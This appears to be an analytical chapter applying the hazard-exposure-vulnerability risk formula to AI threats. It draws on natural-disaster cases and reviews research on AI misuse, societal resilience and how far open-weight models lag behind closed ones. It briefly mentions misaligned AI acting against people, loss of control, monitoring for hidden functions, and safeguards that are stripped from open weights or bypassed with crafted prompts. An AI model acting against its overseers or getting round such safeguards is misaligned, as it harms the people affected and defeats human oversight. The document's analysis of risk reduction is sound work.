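Earthquakes can also cause death tolls out of proportion to their magnitude. In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti, and estimates of the dead range from under 100,000 to more than 300,000. Six weeks later a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed roughly 500 people. Chile enforced strict seismic building standards, while Haiti had no effective code and many buildings in its capital, Port-au-Prince, were made of heavy, poorly reinforced concrete.

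Building standards explain only part of the difference. Magnitude measures the energy released at the source, but the shaking under a house also depends on distance, depth and soil. Haiti's earthquake was shallow and only about 25 km from a capital with more than two million people. Chile's was deeper and began offshore, about 100 km from the nearest large city.

Chile was also much richer, with a state that could enforce a building code and organise a rescue. Many Chileans remembered earlier large earthquakes, while Port-au-Prince had not had a comparable one since the eighteenth century. UNDRR puts Haiti's direct economic losses at about 120 per cent of its GDP, which left the country with little to pay for recovery. Sound buildings did not protect everyone in Chile, where a tsunami caused many of the deaths after the authorities failed to warn the coast properly. The two earthquakes are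 good evidence that vulnerability matters, but we can't tell from them how many lives a building code would have saved in Haiti.

### Rising losses and the levee effect

Economic losses from disasters have risen. PreventionWeb puts average direct losses at US$70–80 billion a year for 1970–2000 and US$180–200 billion for 2001–2020. UNDRR's 2019 assessment reported a steeper rise, from $14 billion a year to more than $140 billion between 1985 and 2014, and attributed it to population growth. But the world's population grew by only about half in those years, so that cannot be the whole explanation. People also own more property, much of it in hazardous places. Better reporting and a changing climate may have added to the totals.

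Total losses can rise while vulnerability falls. If a coast has buildings worth $10 billion and a storm destroys 10 per cent of their value, the loss is $1 billion. A generation later, the coast has sturdier buildings worth $60 billion, and the same storm destroys 4 per cent of their value, so the loss is $2.4 billion. Without the sturdier construction, it would have been $6 billion.

Protection can encourage people to build in dangerous places. The American geographer Gilbert White drew attention to this problem in the 1940s, and researchers now call it the "levee effect". A levee, or embankment, stops the frequent floods, so the land behind it looks safe and people move in. When a rare flood comes over the top, it reaches more people than it would have without the levee.

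In the downstream town, an embankment against the two smaller floods would cut the expected toll from 5.2 deaths a year to 3. If newcomers then settled on the protected land, so that the extreme flood reached 52,000 people instead of 30,000, the expected toll would return to 5.2. But the town would now go a thousand years on average without flood deaths, then lose 5,200 people in one night, rather than the 3,000 it would have lost without the newcomers.

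Less growth would have the same effect if residents who have never seen a flood also stopped practising evacuation. With 39,000 people exposed and a death rate of 13.3 per cent instead of 10, the result is again about 5.2. The town can keep most of the benefit by restricting new housing behind the embankment and maintaining its sirens and shelters.

Embankments failed in this way during Cyclone Sidr. Prothom Alo's *Memories of Sidr still weep in silence* reports that in most places water poured over the embankments into the villages, then the embankments collapsed as the water drained back. Many residents had received warnings but could not imagine a storm of that size. This account shows how protection fails in an extreme event, but it doesn't show that the embankments had drawn people to the coast, because farming, fishing or poverty could equally have kept them there.

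### What carries over to human-made threats

Bangladesh could learn from repeated cyclones. Haque and colleagues list 24 between 1960 and 2009, and each gave the government a chance to discover what had failed, such as the shelters that flooded in 1991. Even so, it took more than 20 years and a second catastrophe to get from the storm of 1970 to the low death toll of 1997. Similar learning is possible with a human-made threat that causes many small incidents, but not with one whose first serious event is irreversible.

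Forecasters can also detect a cyclone by satellite before it reaches land, and more than a century of records gives planners some idea of how bad the next one could be. But attackers hide their preparations, and a new technology has no such record. The deaths from lightning in Bangladesh suggest that even a well-prepared country struggles to protect people when it has little warning.

Building shelters in one district does not make a cyclone more likely to hit the next, whereas protecting one target can lead an adaptive attacker to choose another. Evidence from natural hazards is therefore a better guide to accidents and indiscriminate attacks than to attacks on chosen targets.

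Bangladesh had no means of stopping cyclones, so its record cannot show whether shelters would have been better or cheaper than preventing the storms.

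## How researchers apply the three terms to AI

Applying the risk formula to an AI threat requires deciding what counts as the hazard, the exposure and the vulnerability. Some researchers treat an AI system as the hazard, some treat it as something that makes other hazards worse, and some assess the country or company around the model instead of the model itself. The choice affects which remedies a planner looks for. For example, a planner will want to stop terrorists if they count as part of the hazard, but will list them with weaknesses such as a shortage of hospital beds if they count as a vulnerability.

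### Threats to human survival

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first presented in 2016), Liu, Lauta and Maas apply the formula to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. They object that research on it focuses on spectacular hazards, such as a superintelligent AI, and neglects the weaknesses that could let a smaller shock bring down civilisation.

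These researchers define a hazard as an external source of peril and a vulnerability as a weakness in human social, political, economic or legal systems. Exposure is the interface between the two. In the UN glossary, exposure instead refers to the people and assets in a hazard's path. Counting the people exposed would be of little use for existential risks, because these threaten everyone and the count would be the same for every hazard.

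Liu and colleagues then sort vulnerabilities and exposures into four types. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Type | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | People need a constant supply of food, water and air | People live on a planet with supervolcanoes |
| Passive | Nobody has built a defence against asteroids | AI, nuclear power and synthetic biology, as indirect results of other aims |
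| Active | Computers worldwide use chips with the same security defects | Farming and cities destroy forests |
| Intentional | Intelligence services keep quiet about software flaws they could exploit | States keep nuclear weapons as a deterrent |

The last three types of vulnerability (passive, active and intentional) match the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. They describe how a weakness arose, which helps a lawyer work out who should fix it, but they don't rank weaknesses by how many people would die. In the flood-prone town, a missing siren would be a passive vulnerability, and a school that the council built on the low ground without checking the flood map would be an active one. A gap that the council left in the embankment so that barges could unload would be an intentional one.

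This scheme places AI in all three categories. The table of exposures includes AI, the table of vulnerabilities lists misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) as an intended vulnerability, and the text names AI among the technologies that pose existential hazards. A single system could also have several roles. For example, AI-enhanced surveillance might help the authorities catch someone who is engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a dictatorship find its opponents or reveal the position of nuclear weapons that had been safe from a first strike.

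In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) also start from existential risk, but they use the formula to organise research on making AI systems safer. Their definitions of the three factors are close to the UN's. They also define a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, which covers attackers. They use the multiplication sign only to mean that the factors interact.

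They match each factor to a line of research:

- Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, which lowers vulnerability.
- Monitoring research detects misuse, hidden functions and unexpected behaviour, which lowers exposure.
- Alignment research tries to give models safe goals and honest behaviour, which lowers the hazard.
- Research on "systemic safety" deals with the institutions and social conditions around AI, and can lower all three.

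The match is looser than it looks, because the party in danger changes from one line to the next. Suppose a vandal puts a sticker on a stop sign and a self-driving car fails to recognise the sign. If the car is at risk and the sticker is the hazard, a more robust vision system makes the car less vulnerable. For a pedestrian at the junction, however, the car is the hazard, and the same improvement makes it less dangerous. Alignment research treats the model as the source of danger, as in the pedestrian's case.

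Monitoring is harder to assign to a single term. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which spots unusual behaviour in a system. They credit it with reducing an operator's exposure, identifying new hazards and triggering a fail-safe before the system drifts into a worse state. A fail-safe that stops the machine reduces the hazard. Flood warnings are similarly hard to classify. The downstream town's sirens counted as a cut in vulnerability, but a planner who counts only the people still in the zone when the water arrives would call an evacuation a cut in exposure. Either method works if the planner uses it consistently. Anomaly detection and flood warnings both protect people only if somebody acts on the warning.

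Hendrycks and Mazeika also extend the formula by dividing by the ability to cope:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope

The INFORM index multiplies by a *lack* of coping capacity instead of dividing by coping capacity, so its score can never exceed 10. Dividing produces a score that grows without limit as coping capacity approaches zero. The two researchers think it might fall to zero if people lost control of a strong AI system.

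Since this equation is only notional, they use a separate measure for reliability. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) "nines" of reliability, so 90 per cent is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. Each extra nine divides the chance of failure by ten. If a permanent catastrophe had a constant chance of one per cent a year, it would arrive after 100 years on average, and one more nine would extend that to 1,000. They therefore value safety improvements that would seem excessive for an ordinary product. The measure doesn't show whether the next nine should come from a safer model, fewer people within its reach or better protection for them.

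### Medical AI, recommender systems and care robots

Most AI systems don't threaten anyone's survival, and the formula can be more informative about them. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) argue that the EU AI Act's combination of probability and severity is not enough to decide how to reduce a given system's risk. They propose splitting risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and use three kinds of system to show why.

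An AI system that looks for skin cancer may be more accurate than a doctor, but a patient can die if it makes a mistake, so researchers see the hazard as the main concern. A recommender system, which chooses the videos or advertisements a person sees online, does much less harm with any one choice. Its risk comes from exposure, because it influences nearly everyone who uses the large platforms. Social robots in care homes and classrooms reach few people, and when they fail, they usually break a social rule or misread an emotion. The concern is vulnerability, because their users are elderly people or children.

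Strictly speaking, no factor in a product can matter more than another, since halving any of them halves the result. Zanotti and colleagues give no figures, so their claim makes most sense as a comparison between systems. A care robot's users are more vulnerable than a recommender system's, but there are far fewer of them.

The best remedy also need not act on the factor that stands out. Nobody can change the age of a care home's residents, but the manufacturer can make the robot less likely to deceive them, which lowers the hazard, and the home can keep a nurse in the room. Cutting a recommender system's users tenfold would defeat the purpose of the platform, so a regulator would probably look at what the system recommends.

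The factors can also combine. A recommender system on a shopping site may learn to exploit its users' weaknesses to sell them more, and it does the most harm when many people use it and many of them are easy to influence. People who don't use AI may also be exposed, since training and running AI models consumes energy and the resulting emissions affect everyone.

General-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks, make this kind of analysis harder. Zanotti and colleagues call large language models "multi-hazard systems". The same model can give a wrong diagnosis, write malicious software or produce disinformation, and its developer can't list every use in advance. Exposure can also grow fast. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, had a million users within five days.

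They suggest keeping such models out of critical uses, limiting the number of users at first, monitoring the results, and giving priority to vulnerable groups. They acknowledge that a small trial can miss harms that appear only on a large scale. For example, a fault that harms one user in 100,000 has about a one per cent chance of showing up in a trial with 1,000 people. If the developer then released the model to 100 million people, the fault would harm about 1,000 of them.

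### AI as an amplifier of other hazards

Disaster specialists have asked where AI belongs in their existing lists of hazards. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note from UNDRR and the International Science Council, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) looked for hazards that could grow into a global catastrophe. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least 10 per cent of the world's population or changed humanity's future course, with recovery still possible in either case. By their figures, COVID-19 killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population.

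Stauffer and colleagues started from a UN catalogue of 302 hazards, reviewed the research, used 254 responses to a survey of experts and held two consultations. Their final list had ten hazards, including deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons, infrastructure disruption and volcanic gases. They left AI and climate change off the list and treated each as a process that could "create, modify or amplify" other hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures.

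The surveyed experts chose hazards from the catalogue, which apparently contained none related to AI, so they could not have picked one. The separate treatment of AI therefore doesn't show that experts think it less dangerous than volcanic gases. Stauffer and colleagues hoped their note would help the UN update the catalogue.

An amplifier doesn't need its own factor in the formula because it acts through the existing ones. Suppose AI makes an infectious disease outbreak 10 per cent more likely by helping someone modify a pathogen, exposes 10 per cent more people to it by changing how they live, and raises the death rate by 10 per cent because hospitals have come to rely on software that fails under pressure. If the factors multiply, expected deaths rise by 33 per cent (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331), even though each change may look modest to the ministry that deals with it.

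This view is also useful because the remedies for an amplified hazard may already exist. A hospital treats patients the same way whether or not AI helped to modify the pathogen. The view is less complete for an AI system that causes harm through its own actions. Such a system would itself be a source of danger, and the UN's definition of a hazard is broad enough to include it.

### Measuring Australia

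Governments that want to prepare for AI threats need something they can measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the indicator method that disaster researchers use to assess countries. Developers already test what their models can do, but these tests provide little information about the places where people will use the models. The framework, known as SCAF, is meant to provide that information.

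SCAF has three categories, vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and defines them much as disaster researchers do. Its adaptive capacity category includes long-term policies that make an attack less likely or limit the damage. SCAF has no category for exposure, but it counts some measures of exposure, such as population density and the share of people online, towards vulnerability.

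Gandhi and colleagues chose indicators for two risks, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical or biological weapons, and tried them out on Australia using public data. The table gives one example for each category.

| Category | Chemical and biological attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people (OECD average: 4.6) | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more staff suffered an attack (OECD average: 19.5%) |
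| Coping capacity | Two of six Queensland hospitals in a survey had trained for such attacks in the past year | 1.8 million software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| Adaptive capacity | No requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA before sale | 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 |

The trial produced some sensible advice. Australia could improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, screen purchases of dangerous materials, train more people to respond to chemical and biological attacks, and get more government bodies to follow basic security practices. Officials could probably have reached the same conclusions from the individual figures.

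The trial could not show whether Australia is well prepared. Gandhi and colleagues had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable results for other countries, so they gave no overall score. They also found that many of their sources were rankings. A country ranked fifth in the world may still be poorly prepared if the other countries are too.

Some of the indicators conflict. One international index ranks Australia fifth for health system capacity, although the country has only about half the OECD's average number of hospital beds. Another put it in the top tier for cybersecurity in a year when 85 per cent of government bodies fell short of required practice. Without a baseline or evidence about what reduces harm, there is no good way to choose between these figures. Some of the proxies are also weak. Most developers on GitHub are not security specialists, and the table of results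 includes a B-minus that Claude, an AI model, gave to Australia's health response plan.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call the framework a preliminary input. They left out loss of control of AI systems because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to handle it.

The researchers propose that a developer could adjust safeguards to a country's preparedness, for instance by setting how readily a model refuses requests. This works for harm that stays within the country. But a cybercriminal in a well-defended country can attack a hospital in a badly defended one, so the developer would need to know how prepared the victims are, whichever country they are in.

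### Microsoft's public documents

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) applies SCAF to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. It examines how a company's decisions affect everyone else's resilience. Its version of SCAF has 16 indicators: four for vulnerability, four for coping capacity and eight for adaptive capacity.

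They tried it on 21 public documents from Microsoft, partly because the company publishes so much about its AI governance. They searched the documents for 306 keywords, read the matches and assigned 142 excerpts to the indicators.

Coverage was strong where safety measures are also products that Microsoft can sell, such as tools that give each agent a verifiable identity or defend a customer's network. It was weaker where a commitment could cost the company money. Simons and colleagues found no promise of an emergency shutdown or of compensation for people whom agents harm. Microsoft sorts dangerous capabilities into risk levels, but even the critical level, which includes full automation of AI research, leads to further review and mitigation instead of a ban on deployment. The documents also use the terms "digital workers" and "digital colleagues", which may encourage people to trust an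 agent as they would a person.

They conclude that Microsoft's profile is strongest in adaptive capacity. This is partly a result of the method, since half of the indicators belong to that category. Excerpt counts can also mislead. The indicator for correcting errors and repairing harm had 15 excerpts, among the highest totals, but the documents mostly used "remediation" to mean fixing a system, as security engineers do.

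Simons and colleagues read only Microsoft's public statements and could not check whether the company carries them out. They leave it to future work to test whether independent coders would classify the excerpts the same way. They suspect that other companies with similar incentives would have similar gaps, which is plausible but untested. No one has shown that companies with better coverage have fewer or less serious incidents.

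### Where the schemes conflict

SCAF counts the presence of extremist and terrorist groups as a vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition would make such a group a threat, which is a kind of hazard. The vulnerability label is defensible because Gandhi and colleagues are assessing how a society would fare once advanced AI is available, so the AI is the source of danger and local terrorists are one of the conditions that make it worse. The hazard label is also defensible, because residents would be harmed by an attack that terrorists help produce, rather than by the model itself.

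Combining the two approaches can count the same factor twice. Suppose country A has twice as many terrorist groups as country B but is otherwise identical, and the frequency of attacks is proportional to the number of groups. The risk in A should be twice as high. If an analyst estimates the hazard from the frequency of attacks and multiplies it by a vulnerability score that also doubles with the number of groups, the result is four times as high. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with SCAF's cyber indicators, which count the number and severity of past cyberattacks as a vulnerability.

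Misaligned AI is a clearer case. When an AI system acts against people's interests, the system is the hazard, and their vulnerability might be a power grid that they can't run without it. Liu and colleagues may have classed misaligned AI as a vulnerability because they define a hazard as external, and people build AI into their own institutions. "Intended" is still an odd label, because developers intend to build a powerful system but few of them want it to be misaligned. By the chapter's own legal categories, a careless developer would be guilty of negligence.

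Restricting who can use a model reduces both the harm its mistakes do to users and the harm its misuse does to outsiders, and these two effects need separate labels. Suppose a chatbot has a million users. Each year its mistakes seriously harm one user in 10,000, or 100 people, and 20 criminals among the users each use it to harm 50 outsiders, or 1,000 people in total. If the developer then admits only a tenth of the users, chosen at random, the expected harm falls to 10 people from mistakes and 100 from misuse.

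The restriction has reduced exposure to the chatbot's mistakes, because fewer people rely on its answers, though its error rate is the same. It has also reduced the hazard from misuse, because fewer criminals have the tool. Exposure to misuse has not changed, since those criminals can still reach the same outsiders.

This difference affects which users the developer should exclude. Identity checks that exclude only the 20 criminals would prevent all the misuse but almost none of the mistakes. The benefit of excluding people also depends on what they do next. If the criminals switch to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and it works equally well for them, the 1,000 outsiders still come to harm. Honest users who switch may also encounter mistakes elsewhere, but they aren't looking for a way to cause harm, and many will ask a doctor or lawyer instead.

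Researchers also classify restrictions on a model's use in different ways. Zanotti and colleagues treat a ban on using a model for medical diagnosis as a way to reduce the hazard. Simons and colleagues give acceptable-use policies as an example of adaptive capacity, then list "use boundaries" as a vulnerability indicator. If the hazard is the model's errors and patients are the people at risk, the ban lowers exposure, because the model is as error-prone as before but is no longer used to diagnose them. A policy that forbids criminals to write malicious software with the model reduces a hazard, if it is enforced.

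### Naming who is harmed and by what

Most of these conflicts disappear if the analyst first states who is harmed and by what. A measure then acts on the hazard if it makes the source of harm rarer or weaker, on exposure if it reduces the number of people or systems the source can reach, and on vulnerability or coping capacity if it reduces the harm to those reached.

| Case | Label in the scheme | Who is harmed, and by what | Factor |
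|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist groups in a country | Vulnerability (Gandhi and colleagues) | Residents, by an attack that AI helped to prepare | Hazard |
| Misaligned AI | Intended vulnerability (Liu and colleagues) | People, by an AI system that acts against them | Hazard |
| More robust vision in a car | Lower vulnerability (Hendrycks and Mazeika) | Pedestrians, by the car | Lower hazard |
| Wide deployment of AI agents | Vulnerability (Simons and colleagues) | Customers and the public, by agents that fail | Exposure |
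| Fewer users | Lower exposure (Zanotti and colleagues) | Users, by a model's mistakes | Lower exposure |
| Fewer users | Not separately classified | Outsiders, by users who misuse the model | Lower hazard |

Simons and colleagues class four company indicators as vulnerability, but by the same test only humanlike language clearly belongs there, because it makes people more likely to trust an agent that is wrong. Deployment reach measures exposure. The freedom a company gives its agents to act without approval is part of the hazard, and use boundaries can affect either hazard or exposure.

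The measures in SCAF's adaptive capacity also need to be sorted by hazard, exposure and vulnerability, because SCAF groups them by how long they take to work. Screening orders for synthetic DNA reduces the hazard by making a biological attack harder to prepare, while preparing citizens better reduces their vulnerability. A country could earn a high score for adaptive capacity mostly through measures that reduce the hazard, so a high score wouldn't prove that its people could withstand an attack.

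An analyst applying the test has to choose what to treat as the source of harm. In a biological attack, it could be the model, the attacker or the pathogen, and each choice would move some measures from one factor to another. The attack itself is usually the most practical choice, because defenders can then treat everything before it, including the model's help and the attacker's purchases, as part of the hazard. Vaccines and hospital beds then act on exposure or vulnerability. Loss of control may involve no human attacker, so the source of harm is the AI system's own conduct. A measure that makes the system safer therefore acts on the hazard, even if its developer calls the work "resilience".

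## Arguments for and against relying on exposure and vulnerability

Sorting measures into hazard, exposure and vulnerability leaves open which of them deserve the most effort. Most proposals for managing AI risk act on the models themselves, by training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, or restricting who may use them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that this will not be enough and that societies should put more work into "adaptation", which they define as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread.

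### Three premises for adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues begin with the falling cost of training AI models. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of capability therefore applies to more developers each year, and might one day apply to individuals at home. Bernardi and colleagues consider oversight on that scale impractical and undesirable. A rule that covers only the most capable current models would be easier to enforce, but it would stop covering dangerous models once newer ones overtook them.

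The second premise is that safeguards are never failsafe. Some developers release models without any, partly because safeguards can make a product worse. Small teams with a model's weights, the parameters that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train its safeguards away, and users without the weights can often bypass the safeguards with carefully written prompts. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

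An imperfect safeguard can still be worth having. A filter that stops 95 per cent of attempts at misuse cuts the hazard twentyfold if everyone it stops gives up, but someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of getting through. Some protection also remains after a model's weights are released. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, although the model may lose some useful abilities.

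Thirdly, restrictions block good uses. A model that refuses questions about virology may hinder a terrorist, but also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease. Keeping weights private prevents outsiders from studying and adapting a model, and leaves more decisions with a few companies. If society could withstand more misuse, developers could safely release more.

This premise supports adaptation less than it seems to, because adaptation can burden honest people too. When a supplier checks orders for synthetic DNA, for example, honest laboratories have to wait because of other people's misuse. The burdens therefore have to be compared for each measure separately.

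### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write emails tailored to a company's staff, steals secret documents and sells them to a foreign government.

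| Intervention | Aim | Examples | Factor in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or more costly | Credible threats of punishment; hiding staff contact details | Mainly hazard, sometimes exposure |
| Defence | Stop the use from causing the first harm | Training staff to spot fake emails; limiting access to sensitive files | Mainly vulnerability, sometimes exposure |
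| Remedy | Limit the damage that follows | Planting false documents among the real ones | Vulnerability, through coping capacity |

The last column, which is not theirs, again treats the attack as the source of harm, so a threat of prison acts on the hazard. Hiding contact details makes an attack harder to prepare and puts some employees out of the criminal's reach.

Adaptation is therefore broader than lowering exposure and vulnerability. Even if the model is unchanged, the hazard still depends on how many people want to attack and whether they can get the other things they need. In their road safety example, Bernardi and colleagues credit part of the fall in pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom to speed limits, which weaken the hazard to pedestrians. An argument for adaptation can thus support a good deal of hazard suppression, as long as it happens outside the AI companies.

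The scheme is a way of finding options. Bernardi and colleagues apply it to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, but say they make no claims about the merits of the measures they list.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists attack power grids or make pathogens, but disputes that governments should respond by trying to indefinitely prevent such models from spreading.

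Toner's main reason is that leading models cost more and more to train, while any given capability gets cheaper to reproduce. Each new leading model needs more computing power than the last, so governments can find the few companies able to train one. But once a model can do something dangerous, other developers can reproduce that ability more cheaply every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that bomb-makers needed less uranium each year, and that it needed less enrichment. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

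Real nuclear controls did not have that problem. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University notes that nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was still somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Toner proposes treating the lag between the leading models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help power companies rework their security, build new capabilities into defensive software, or stockpile protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting a capability earlier or delaying its spread.

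So she supports some hazard suppression to gain time. Suppose a new capability would allow ten attacks a year that cost £1 million each. Delaying its spread by six months prevents five attacks and saves £5 million once. Preparation that halves the loss from each attack saves £5 million every year. The delay is worth much more if defenders use it to prepare.

Toner limits the argument in two ways. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years. She also excludes loss of control, because society has long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than humans. She thinks restricting the leading models makes more sense for that danger, since those models still need enormous computing clusters.

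### How far open-weight models lag behind

Toner's plan depends on how long the buffer lasts, and the best available measure is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI put this lag at four months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

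The criterion for "significantly better" was lenient towards open-weight models. Edwards and Emberson resampled the test results many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in 5 per cent of the samples. When they required its score to be higher outright, the gap grew to six months.

The true gap between closed and open-weight models may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their strongest models. The gap also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI counts from the last day before a significantly better model appeared, but defenders can start preparing when a capability first appears. For example, GPT-5, a closed model, scored 150 in August 2025, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 more than eight months later,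 in April 2026.

The gap also differs between skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

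More recent estimates fall in a similar range. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. It calculates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Epoch AI's figures for the average lag rose from three months for 2023–2025 to four in early 2026.

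These figures support Bernardi and colleagues' conclusion better than their reasoning. They expected capabilities to spread because more organisations could afford to train advanced models. Open release spreads capabilities more directly, because one developer trains a large model and publishes the weights, and nobody else has to train anything. Bengio and colleagues stress that the developer can't take the weights back.

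Only a few developers publish open-weight models close to the best, and governments could in principle forbid it. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' cyber risks leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A US ban would not have bound the Chinese companies behind many of the leading open-weight models, so an effective ban would need agreement between rival states. This obstacle is more political than technical, and it could change.

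Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for it uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one such chip scored 23 points below the leading model. An attacker could rent the computers, but their owner would have a chance to notice. This obstacle lasts longer than the four-month gap, though probably not by much. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models from no more than a year earlier.

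For most purposes, restricting access to a model gives defenders about three to eight months before an open-weight equivalent appears, and perhaps a year before one runs on a home computer. That is enough time for a hospital to install backups, but not enough for it to replace all its old equipment or for a country to build a vaccine industry.

### Hazards that are too large or grow too fast

Preparation does little against some hazards, however long the warning. Even Liu and colleagues, who want more attention to vulnerability, accept that averting some existential risks may require direct technical solutions. In the formula, if a hazard reaches everyone and kills everyone it reaches, exposure is the whole of humanity and vulnerability is 1. A shelter programme that saved half of humanity would still leave about four billion people dead. Unless people can escape or survive the hazard, the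 only way to reduce the risk is to make the hazard less likely.

They reply that a direct solution closes only one path to disaster. A government that had paid for research on safe superintelligent AI might treat the problem as solved and avoid harder reforms, while weaker AI systems continued to destabilise politics or nuclear deterrence. This is a good reason to work on vulnerability as well, but not instead of removing a hazard that nobody could survive.

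Rapid growth in a hazard is hard to offset by reducing exposure and vulnerability, even when people can survive the hazard. If the hazard quadruples in a year and society cuts exposure × vulnerability by a fraction *c*, the risk changes by a factor of 4 × (1 − *c*). The risk stays level only if *c* is 75 per cent. A cut of 50 per cent, which would be a fine result against floods, still lets the risk double. To keep the risk at its original level, the total cut has to reach 94 per cent after a second year of quadrupling and 98 per cent after a third.

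Vulnerability to natural hazards has never fallen nearly that fast worldwide. The death rate that Formetta and Feyen measured fell by a factor of 6.5 over about 27 years, or roughly 7 per cent a year.

Fourfold growth in a year is plausible for some measures of AI capability. Mozilla puts the doubling time for the task length of closed models at 5.5 months, which amounts to a 4.5-fold increase in a year. But capability and hazard can grow at different rates. A criminal gang that writes malicious software four times as fast may still have only three people to choose victims and negotiate ransoms, so it may not carry out four times as many attacks.

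Growth offsets measures that act on the hazard just as quickly. If safeguards block 75 per cent of misuse, a quadrupling of attempts brings successful misuse back to its original level. Fast growth is therefore a reason to prefer measures that prevent nearly all of the loss, whichever factor they reduce. If attempts quadruple every year, growth takes more than three years to offset a measure that prevents 99 per cent of the loss, but only six months to offset one that prevents half. Stopping the growth, for instance by not building the next model, would avoid this problem.

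Defenders may also get faster. AI systems already find unknown software flaws, which lets developers repair them early, and they could speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Bengio and colleagues warn that the same tools may help attackers, and cite one study suggesting that offence has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, an AI risk researcher, called this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Delangue is probably right about software that updates itself, but Papadatos's objection probably holds for any defence that needs a procurement budget.

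### Untested measures and unpaid bills

Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI threats. The examples in Bengio and colleagues' survey of measures come from threats that didn't involve AI.

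This gap is serious, but it isn't a reason to rely on safeguards instead, because the same report finds that attackers still get past models' safeguards at a high rate. Experience with older threats is also useful evidence when AI changes only the speed or number of attacks. An offline backup restores a hospital's files whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code. That experience is weaker evidence for threats whose nature AI changes.

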